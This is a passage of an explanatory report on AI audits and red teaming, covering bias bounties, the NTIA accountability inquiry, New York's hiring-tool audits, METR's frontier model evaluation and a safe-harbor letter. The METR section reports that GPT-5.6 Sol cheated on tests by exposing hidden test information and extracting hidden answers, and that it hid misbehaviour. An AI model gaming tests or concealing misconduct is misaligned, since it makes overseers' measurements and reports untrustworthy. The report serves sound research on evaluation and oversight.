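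The invitation covered 21 tasks on the organizers' laptops. A participant who continued testing at home on her own account would have been back under the ordinary terms of service. Participants also couldn't use the event to test features the companies had not offered. The companies were to receive the data, and the design partners were given the 2024 analysis to review before publication, though its authors say they worked independently. The event would not qualify as a third-party audit under the stricter definition.

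### Why a bias is harder to report and fix

Sovereign Tech's *Bug Bounties and FOSS* recounts how the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used piece of software, released an update to close a severe hole that somebody had found. The organizers of Twitter's contest concluded that many of the cropping biases came from the eye-tracking data used to train the model. Twitter could not fix those biases by replacing a faulty line of code. A company in that position can retrain the model on other data, which may introduce new biases, or stop using it, as Twitter was already doing.

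Bias is also harder to prove than a security flaw. One request shows that the online shop leaks its customers' orders, but one badly cropped photo is weak evidence of racial bias, since the model may have reacted to the lighting. A tester has to compare many pictures and then persuade the company that the difference matters. The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* used household photos labeled by income and found that the model favored cheap rooms but expensive objects. The report described this as potentially harmful stereotyping and underrepresentation. Another reader might see a quirk with no clear victim, and it isn't obvious what the company should change.

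Even an agreed fix can count as a new flaw. A developer who makes a chatbot add disclaimers to every answer about a minority might prevent some stereotypes but fail the overcorrection challenge. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, calls such harms "pervasive but difficult to measure".

The waiting period before publication also loses much of its purpose when the flaw is bias. Publishing a security hole early helps criminals, but an attacker gains very little from learning that a hiring tool ranks women too low, and the tool keeps ranking them too low while researchers wait to publish.

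### Publicity and fixes

Critics suspected that these events benefited companies more than the people AI harms. Dennler and colleagues warned that bounties can let a company appear to address ethical problems while changing little. Lopez, cited by Kucenko and colleagues, argued that Twitter's contest mainly strengthened the company's position in the debate about bias. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which includes DEF CON among its six cases, is subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?"

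The record of fixes gives the critics considerable support. Twitter had started to abandon automatic cropping before its contest began, though it promised to use the scoring rubric in its own reviews. Mislove wrote that the companies would get the DEF CON data to improve their models, but the summary of the 2024 analysis mentions no changes by any of them.

The organizers respond that their goals went beyond fixing the chatbots. Developers normally test in private and decide what counts as a failure, and Austin Carson of SeedAI argued that a small group can't foresee how people with different lives will use a chatbot. The event also produced a large set of conversations that researchers can study and developers can use for testing. These are fair reasons to hold the event, but they don't show that any chatbot became less biased.

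The AI Village changed the format in 2024. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes that year's event as "less flashy and more procedural". Participants looked for major flaws in a language model, whereas in 2023 they had looked for single prompts that produced a bad answer. The 2024 approach comes closer to producing the evidence needed to support a claim of bias.

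Later prize money went to finding failures other than bias. In 2025 Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, held one on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. The prizes came to $171,800, about 25 times Twitter's total. The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor and ruled on appeals, and its US counterpart helped judge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the companies that helped fund it.

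## The US government's AI accountability inquiry, 2023–2024

Four months before members of the public tested chatbots at DEF CON, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked how AI companies could prove that their systems deserve trust. NTIA is part of the US Commerce Department and advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It works mostly on broadband and radio spectrum, but it also advises on exemptions from Section 1201 of the DMCA. NTIA cannot order an AI company to undergo an audit, so its inquiry could lead only to advice. It asked about independent audits and legal obstacles to outside research in the same document, so fairness researchers, security researchers and safety organizations could all answer the same questions.

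### The request for comment

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, published on April 13, 2023, contained 34 questions. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), which collects reports of flaws in AI systems much as security researchers do for ordinary software, pointed out that there was no draft policy to criticize. ARVA sent NTIA a comment.

Several of the questions bear directly on the two campaigns:

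- Timing: at what stage of design, development and deployment should an audit take place, and how often?
- Access: what keeps information from outside examiners, and what policies would help researchers get it?
- Legal barriers: do terms of service, nondisclosure agreements or trade secrets get in the way of audits?
- Cost: what do audits cost, and who should pay?
- Compulsion: should the government require audits, widen auditors' access to AI systems, or do something else?

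NTIA noted that "audit" and "assessment" have no fixed meanings. An assessment is often a company's own review of its system, while an audit is often an outsider's check of the system against accepted benchmarks. NTIA defined independent audits broadly, from "adversarial" audits, which outsiders carry out without the company's help, to cooperative ones with deep access. It cited the disputed Pymetrics-funded study of hiring software as an example of a cooperative audit. The study's first author was Christo Wilson, one of the professors who had sued over the CFAA.

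The questions reflected the concerns of fairness researchers more than those of safety organizations. NTIA listed eight goals that audits might serve, and the first two were to keep AI systems from contributing to harmful discrimination and to misinformation. The list included safety but did not mention weapons or loss of human control. NTIA still drew on work from both groups, citing *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* and Twitter's bias contest in a footnote on ways to encourage audits. On the day the request came out, the forum post *NTIA: AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) urged readers who knew about AI safety or governance to submit comments.

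### Who replied

NTIA (2023) announced in June that it had received roughly 1,447 comments. The inquiry's final report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), attributes about 1,250 to individuals writing for themselves and about 175 to organizations or people writing on behalf of one. Industry sent about 48% of the organizational comments, nonprofit advocacy groups 37%, and universities and other research organizations 15%. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*.

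The total is a poor measure of public demand for audits because nearly half of the individuals complained that companies were training generative AI on copyrighted work without permission, payment or credit. NTIA left that subject almost entirely to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, which were already studying it.

### What the commenters asked for

NTIA quoted the comments at length in two chapters of its report, *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) and *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024). One comment was *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023), from the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Another came from a body that NTIA calls only "ARC", evidently the Alignment Research Center, a safety organization whose evaluation team later became METR. The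 table compares their requests with those of six other commenters.

| Commenter | Type of organization | Request or argument |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) | Digital-rights nonprofit with a civil-rights program | Laws that set standards for AI systems and make violators liable, with published audits as a source of evidence |
| Mozilla's Open Source Audit Tooling project | Project on tools for outside auditors | Tools for collecting data, and a safe harbor against retaliation for publishing unfavorable results |
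| ARC | Safety organization | As much access for auditors as a thief would have after stealing the model |
| GovAI | Research organization concerned with advanced AI | A secure research connection to models, with more access for more trusted researchers |
| Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | University research center | Mandatory access for researchers who evaluate general-purpose models, subject to the provider's consent |
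| AI Policy and Governance Working Group | Expert group | Access for qualified researchers and auditors, and a narrow safe harbor for good-faith audits |
| Anthropic | AI developer | A warning that holding developers solely responsible for all harms could slow progress |
| Google DeepMind | AI developer | Clear rules on who is liable when somebody misuses an AI system |

Mozilla's project, ARC, GovAI, the working group and many others wanted outsiders to have more access than an ordinary user account gives. NTIA wrote in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), another chapter of the report, that commenters named lack of access to the components of AI systems as one of the chief barriers to accountability.

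But they wanted this access for different reasons. CDT was thinking of people whom an AI system has already harmed. It explained that a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects because of her disability may not know that software was involved, let alone what data the vendor trained it on, so she may lack even the basic evidence that a lawsuit requires. A published audit of the hiring tool could supply some of that evidence. In its request, NTIA had cited CDT's guidance on auditing hiring software both before and after employers start using it.

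ARC argued that auditors must be able to test a model under the same conditions as a thief who had stolen its weights. The thief would not have to get past the company's filters and could train the model further. As an example to follow, ARC cited the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city. An audit of this kind may have to take place before the model's release, since a thief can steal an unreleased model.

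NTIA concluded that the amount of access should depend on the question. It wrote that inputs and outputs "may be enough" to find out whether a system discriminates, but that assessing what malicious users could do with an advanced model may take much more access. That is a sensible rule for planning a test, though Casper and colleagues would dispute that black-box access is enough even to detect discrimination.

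Commenters also differed on how much to require by law. Stanford's center asked for mandatory access but would have let the provider withhold consent. A provider could then turn away the researchers it least wanted to see, which would defeat much of the purpose of a mandate. The working group wanted policy to "encourage or require (as applicable)" evaluations by every company that develops or deploys AI. Three individuals, Olivia Erickson, Zachary Fox and M Eifler, wanted the law to require companies that build large language models for commercial use to allow third-party audits of where their data comes from and how they store and use it, with stricter rules for larger companies.

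Some supporters of audits worried that lawmakers would expect too much of them. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, warned NTIA against treating audits as "silver bullets". It feared that companies would commission audits to escape liability, and proposed that developers, deployers and auditors share liability. Researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago argued that procedures such as audits must come with firm limits on how companies may build and use AI. For example, an audit may show that a hiring tool is biased, but someone still needs the authority to stop an employer from using it.

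Twenty-three state and territory attorneys general signed a joint comment, the Boston and Chicago researchers wrote another, and the working group filed one on behalf of its members. But CDT, Mozilla's project, ARC and GovAI filed separate comments, and the similarities between them do not show that the organizations coordinated.

### The eight recommendations

NTIA published its report on March 27, 2024. The report described accountability as a chain in which companies disclose information and give access so that independent evaluators can examine their systems, and the findings lead to consequences through regulation, lawsuits or the market. It made eight recommendations to the federal government, grouped into guidance, support and regulatory requirements.

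Three of the eight recommendations concern guidance. Federal agencies should help write guidelines for AI audits, including standards for certifying auditors. They should improve and standardize what companies disclose about their systems, for example through labels modeled on food labels, which NTIA thought possible without new legislation. They should also recommend how existing liability rules apply to AI and where those rules need additions.

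In its recommendations on support, NTIA said the government should pay for the people and tools that independent evaluation needs. It listed test data, computing power, trained staff, prizes and bounties for red teaming, and "appropriate access" to AI systems for researchers, with safeguards for privacy, security and intellectual property. It also recommended more research on how to test AI systems.

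The remaining three recommendations involve regulation. Agencies should require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI "as needed", under their existing powers or new ones. The government should build its capacity to deal with risks that cut across industries, perhaps by keeping public or internal registers of high-risk uses, harmful incidents and audits. It should also require its contractors, suppliers and grant recipients to follow sound practices for any AI they use in government-funded work.

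NTIA's recommendation on required evaluations came closest to what the campaigns wanted. It covered systems with a high risk of harming "rights or safety", a phrase broad enough for both a discriminatory hiring tool and a model that helps build weapons. For some systems, NTIA wanted evaluation both before release and periodically afterward. But agencies were to judge the risk from how and where people use a system. That approach suits a hiring tool, which has a known purpose, much better than a new general-purpose model, because safety organizations want to know what the model can do before anyone has settled on a use for it.

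NTIA also left agencies wide discretion. It wrote that high-risk systems should face mandatory evaluation or certification "in some circumstances", without specifying which. Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, was firmer when he presented the report to reporters, saying that the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems" (Roll Call, *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*, 2024). His examples were systems that directly affect people's physical safety or health, a category that would leave out most of the cases fairness researchers study.

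### Researcher access and safe harbor in the report

In its chapter on access, NTIA listed three risks of letting outsiders examine AI systems. Researchers may face lawsuits for copyright infringement, breach of contract or getting around terms of service. Companies may lose trade secrets or expose the controls that prevent misuse. People whose data an evaluator sees may lose their privacy, for example when a test for bias in lending requires real loan applications.

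NTIA suggested ways to reduce the last two risks. A company can let researchers query a model through a controlled connection without giving them a copy, and researchers can disguise personal details before they store the data. NTIA also saw a need to vet researchers before they access certain parts of a system, but the Knight Institute's safe harbor requires no such approval. The two approaches are compatible if vetting applies only to access that the company has to provide, such as access to the model's weights, and people remain free to test a public chatbot without it.

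Vetting does not address the first risk, lawsuits. NTIA acknowledged that the Supreme Court's decision in Van Buren had not fully dispelled researchers' fears, and noted that several commenters had proposed a safe harbor. It discussed the idea in its chapter on liability and distinguished protection for researchers from protection for AI companies. Senator Dick Durbin opposed exempting companies from liability for harm their AI systems cause, and Global Partners Digital, a human-rights organization, also rejected liability waivers. Mozilla's project, the Boston and Chicago researchers and others supported protection for researchers. The working group wanted its safe harbor to cover industry as well as researchers, provided they took part in audits in good faith.

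Few commenters had addressed safe harbors. NTIA concluded that the government should examine the options thoroughly and consult both the people AI affects and those who would gain legal protection. Its summary of the eight recommendations mentions researcher access but not a safe harbor.

For a researcher who wants to test how a chatbot responds to people in distress, NTIA prioritized the less urgent problem. She can run her main test with an ordinary account, but she has no promise that the company will not sue her or close the account. In an open letter on a safe harbor the same month, researchers asked AI companies directly for that promise.

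### Objections from opponents of regulation

In Wiley Connect's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, a law firm told its business clients that NTIA wanted regulation as well as voluntary measures. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the call for regulation in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024). She argued that regulation would make American companies spend money on "more auditors and lawyers" instead of the AI developers and engineers they should be hiring. She preferred voluntary frameworks because they can adapt as AI changes.

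Her point about adaptability has some merit. NTIA had warned in its request that narrow audits can create a false sense of assurance, and that people may never agree on a standard for some goals. A law that locked in today's tests could make companies pay for audits that reveal little. But a voluntary framework lets companies refuse access, and commenters had named lack of access as one of the main obstacles. NTIA's proposal was also narrower than a general audit mandate, since it limited compulsory evaluation to high-risk systems and let agencies decide when to require it.

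### The recommendations after January 2025

NTIA's recommendations were not binding, and some of them relied on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order had given the National Institute of Standards and Technology much of the work on testing guidelines. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the order and to reverse anything that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. NTIA had called the founding of the US AI Safety Institute an important step. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

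The new administration did not take up NTIA's plan to require independent evaluations of high-risk AI, but it remained interested in testing. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal work on evaluating AI systems. This resembles NTIA's recommendation on research, though it does not show that the report influenced the plan. *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* (Werner, 2024), a post for the AI auditing company BABL AI updated in March 2026, notes the change of direction but still ranks NTIA's report among the most comprehensive federal efforts to define AI accountability.

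## Two meanings of "AI audit": a hiring-tool check and a frontier model evaluation

When NTIA asked about audits in April 2023, it noted that the word had no fixed meaning. That July, a New York City law took effect that requires yearly bias audits of hiring software. In June 2026, METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to judge whether its skill at software and research work had reached a dangerous level. METR calls this an evaluation, but Brundage and colleagues count a similar METR review, of a risk report by Anthropic, among the first audits of a frontier developer. The New York audits and METR's evaluation differ in nearly every respect:

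| | Bias audit under Local Law 144 | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A tool that selects or scores job applicants | A general-purpose model |
| Criterion | A prescribed calculation with no pass mark | METR's own measure, and a danger threshold that OpenAI wrote |
| Evidence | Records of past applicants, or test data | The model's attempts at software tasks, and information from OpenAI |
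| Access | Whatever the employer and the software vendor provide | The model, a version without its usual safeguards, its written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire |
| Auditor | A firm that the employer hires | A nonprofit that takes no payment from AI companies but signed a nondisclosure agreement |
| Result | A table of rates and ratios on the employer's website | A public report that OpenAI had to approve |
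| Consequence | The law requires none | No rule requires any |

### The impact ratio

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains how auditors calculate impact ratios for these tools. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the rate at which it selects people from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Black women. If the tool gives scores, a group's rate is the share of its members who score above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate.

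Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The men's selection rate is 60/200 = 0.30 and the women's is 42/200 = 0.21, so the women's impact ratio is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70. Federal regulators follow a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, and generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The women's ratio would have been 0.8 if the tool had advanced six more of them.

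Women got through at 70% of the men's rate. If the tool's choices had nothing to do with sex, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25, so the employer ought to look for an explanation. The gap could exist because fewer of the women had the experience the job requires, or because the tool marked down women who were just as good as the men, and the ratio would be 0.70 in both cases. A tool with a ratio of 1 could still reject the best-qualified women, or turn away older and disabled applicants, whom the law doesn't require the auditor to count.

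The auditor also leaves out applicants who don't state their sex or race, and they could change the result. If another 50 women had applied without giving their sex and the tool had rejected them all, the women's rate would fall to 42/250 and their ratio to 0.56. If it had advanced all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.23. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the share fell to 28%. Some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits.

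The figures may also have little to do with the employer that publishes them. Auditors may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, and JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports that appear to share some results. An auditor with too few records may use test data, which the law barely defines. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in which a random-number generator had produced the applicants' scores, so an audit based on it can't reveal anything about how the tool treats people.

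*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors normally see the vendor's code or training data.

### Missing audits and weak enforcement

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice telling candidates about the tool.

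These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. For instance, the law covers a tool if its score counts for more than any other criterion, but not if managers give the score and other factors equal weight, so two companies can use identical software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The sample also came mainly from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and 124 of them had no New York jobs open at the time.

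The published results looked good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Both findings can be true because each audit reports many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

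Employers with bad results have good reason to keep them private. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The city doesn't require an employer to act on a low ratio, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, but a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a lawsuit. Since December 2025, New York State law has expressly allowed claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even if the employer didn't intend it. If the city finds out that an employer hasn't posted its audit, it can fine the employer up to $1,500 per violation per day.

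The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

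The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a bigger budget and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who objected to Facebook's treatment of the New York University researchers when he was an FTC official. *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a warning to businesses from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities.

### METR's three answers

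METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, regardless of how long the model takes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate declines as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model that finishes almost all ten-minute tasks, half of four-hour tasks and few day-long tasks has a horizon of roughly four hours.

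METR had trouble deciding what counted as success when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model slipped code into its interim submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

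METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, and the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

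The estimates are so far apart because the long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. If enough attempts at those tasks change from failure to success, the crossing point moves well past the longest task in the test, and METR is then estimating performance on tasks it never gave the model. Each way of scoring also has an obvious bias. Counting every cheat as a failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the loophole. If cheats count as successes, the model gets the same credit for finding the answer as for writing the program. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

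METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. METR based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. The conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI supplied those scores and set the threshold.

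METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had also shared internal incidents in which the model misbehaved and tried to hide it, and METR reasoned that a company able to notice this would probably notice something worse. By the same reasoning, METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary tests before release can't settle this, because the answer requires deep access to a company's internal systems, the kind an evaluator working inside the company might have.

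Under the nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and that METR changed none of its conclusions in response. But it says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The agreement alone disqualifies METR's evaluation under the stricter definition of a third-party audit, and a New York bias audit fails the same definition because the employer pays for it.

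### The fairness tradition

The best-known fairness audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), had no client and needed no company's cooperation. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin tone. None of the products misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM.

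The next year, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published the results of a repeat test in *Actionable Auditing*. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. They also tested two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named and found error rates of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos.

The comparison suggests that publishing the companies' names pushed them to improve, though the control group was only two unnamed companies, which may have differed in other ways. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect, so their products may have improved less on other photographs. Still, these audits produced measurable change, which nobody has shown for Local Law 144. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the companies and the test, and published the results whether the companies liked them or not. In New York, the employer decides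 whether the law applies, hires the auditor and posts the result.

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini drew on this experience in 2022 when they called for mandatory audits. They wanted companies to tell people when an algorithm makes a decision about them and to disclose the main findings of audits. They also wanted the people most likely to be harmed to take part in the audits.

In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues, again including Raji, classified audits by who carries them out, including regulators, law firms, journalists, academics, civil society groups and consultants. They found that only some of these audits produced the accountability the auditors wanted, and that the outcome depended on the auditor's institutional setting as well as on the method. A technically sound measurement can therefore have no effect if nobody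 has the power or the incentive to act on it.

### The frontier safety tradition

Black-box access was enough for Buolamwini and Gebru because they were looking for a fault, and they could demonstrate one by showing a high error rate on ordinary photographs. Safety organizations often have to judge whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, and harmless answers cannot establish that, however many there are.

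Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access largely because of this problem. An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter the output, and use the results to search for a prompt that breaks the safeguards. An auditor without the weights has to rely largely on trial and error. Deeper access also helps an auditor explain a failure, which makes it easier to fix. Companies object that deeper access could leak their most valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on the company's premises, or run their tools through a controlled connection without receiving a copy of the model.

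Even white-box access has limits, because researchers still understand only part of what happens inside a large model. An auditor who sees everything may still fail to recognize a danger. This weakens any promise of certainty, but it is hardly a reason to give auditors less access.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues went further and proposed auditing the whole company. Brundage's organization is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and three of his co-authors work at METR. Brundage and his co-authors warn that an accurate audit of one system can still give a wrong picture of the company. For example, a developer might protect its public chatbot well while its staff use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions, or it might store the model weights where a thief could reach them.

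The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1, limited assurance: the auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system and relies heavily on what the company says. This would cost about $300,000 to $600,000.
- AAL-2, moderate assurance: over several months at least, the auditor gets partial access to the model's internals, reads internal safety documents, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's own tests. The auditor also checks that the model under examination is the one customers use. The cost might be $1 million or more.
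- AAL-3, high assurance: auditors watch the company continuously for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine any decision. The company may not pay them.
- AAL-4, very high assurance: several teams look for deliberate deception, using unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records from the computing hardware. This level is meant to be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

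Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the minimum for all frontier AI and the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They estimate the two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year, and say neither is feasible yet. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol closely matches their description of AAL-1.

### Audits in the accounting sense

A financial auditor examines statements that a company's managers have prepared under published accounting standards. She gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether the statements follow those standards in all important respects. She doesn't judge whether the company is a good investment, so a company that lost money can get a favorable opinion if it reports the loss correctly.

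The lack of a pass mark therefore doesn't distinguish a New York bias audit from a financial one. The city prescribes a calculation, and another auditor could check whether the first had followed it. But auditors interpret even this short rule differently. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, yet Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the highest.

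METR had no agreed standard for how to score cheating, how many long tasks a test needs or what time horizon is too dangerous. Another competent evaluator could have reported 11 hours or 270 hours from the same data without breaking any accepted rule. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields, but they call it one as a starting point. They also say that auditing requires meaningful safety standards for companies to meet.

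Evaluators have begun to write rules for their own working conditions. Several organizations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they disclose conflicts of interest and the circumstances of each test. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reported SecureBio's disclosure that it got four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. That information helps readers judge how much weight to give SecureBio's findings, but AEF-1 sets no requirements for a model's results.

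One argument for leaving that open for now is that evaluators may need to experiment before anyone can write a useful standard. If a rule adopted in 2025 had set a maximum time horizon, it would have been unclear a year later whether GPT-5.6 Sol complied. METR makes a similar argument for developing its methods without the extra friction of formal oversight. But leaving the question open also lets a company cite an exploratory evaluation as though it had passed an audit.

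### What each side finds missing

Fairness researchers complain that people concerned with advanced AI overlook those whom automated systems already harm. In 2023 Gebru and three colleagues made this objection to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, saying the letter focused on hypothetical dangers. The AVERI-linked proposal is partly open to the same complaint. Its four categories of risk are deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Its examples do not include discrimination, although Brundage and colleagues say readers could accept their approach and choose a different set of risks. The proposal also leaves out companies that only use other developers' models, which would exclude most employers covered by Local Law 144.

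AI safety advocates complain that checks on a finished product come too late and cover too little. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too. For instance, if a vendor builds a hiring tool on a chatbot model, an auditor who sees only the tool's selections would learn nothing about how the developer trained the model or protects it from tampering.

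An audit of the developer alone would also miss differences between employers. Employers set different cutoff scores for the same hiring tool, so it may pass similar shares of men and women at one company and very different shares at another. An auditor needs the employer's records to detect this, and neither the developer nor an evaluator like METR would normally have them. Brundage and colleagues accept this point and want audits of frontier developers to work alongside checks on how particular industries use AI.

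## The 2024 open letter on a safe harbor for AI evaluation

On March 5, 2024, three weeks before NTIA published its recommendations, a group of researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their products in good faith. They published the request as an open letter on an MIT website, together with *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the 23-author paper by Longpre and colleagues. They sent the letter to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the image-generator company Midjourney.

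The signatories asked companies to change their policies voluntarily, and DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes their two requests. The first was a legal safe harbor for "good faith independent AI safety, security, and trustworthiness research" by people who follow established rules for disclosing flaws. The second was for independent reviewers to judge researchers' applications for access, which would protect careful researchers from losing their accounts and address the worry that companies choose their own evaluators.

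The signatories warned AI companies against "repeating the mistakes of social media platforms". Longpre and colleagues modeled the legal safe harbor on the Knight Institute's proposal for platform research. They argued that AI companies can control outside research more tightly than platforms do. Anyone can read a public post, but the leading AI models require an account, and outsiders can't see what a model tells other users.

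### Who signed

The Washington Post's *Top AI researchers ask OpenAI, Meta and more to allow independent research* reported more than 100 signatories on the day of publication. The letter stayed open for signatures. Lucas Mearian of Computerworld reported more than 150, ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* reported more than 300, and by late June a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists put the number at over 350. Some press reports also discussed the 2023 call for a pause in AI training, a separate letter with its own signatories.

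The Post and Mearian named nine signatories between them. Several were fairness researchers, including Inioluwa Deborah Raji; Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, a former White House adviser; and Dhanaraj Thakur of the Center for Democracy and Technology. Julia Angwin, a journalist who had worked on ProPublica's analysis of reoffending scores, also signed. Subhabrata Majumdar, the president of ARVA, was the signatory closest to the security researchers.

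Neither article named anyone from METR, Redwood Research or SecureBio, but nine names out of several hundred are too few to show that safety organizations stayed away. People who work on severe risks took an interest in the paper. Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, gave feedback on it. In October 2024 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, hosted a talk on the paper by its lead author, Shayne Longpre. The paper's list of dangers includes biased answers, instructions for self-harm and help with weapons of mass destruction, so each of the three groups could find its own concern there.

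Drawing on the Algorithmic Justice League's report on bug bounties, ARVA also argued in support that even voluntary policies could lead to deeper change, because companies would learn how to turn reports of harm into fixes. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who works with ARVA and co-wrote the paper, told the Post that researchers otherwise have an effect only through "'gotcha' moments" that publicly embarrass a company. He thought this narrowed the kinds of flaws that people investigate.

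### Seven companies' policies in early 2024

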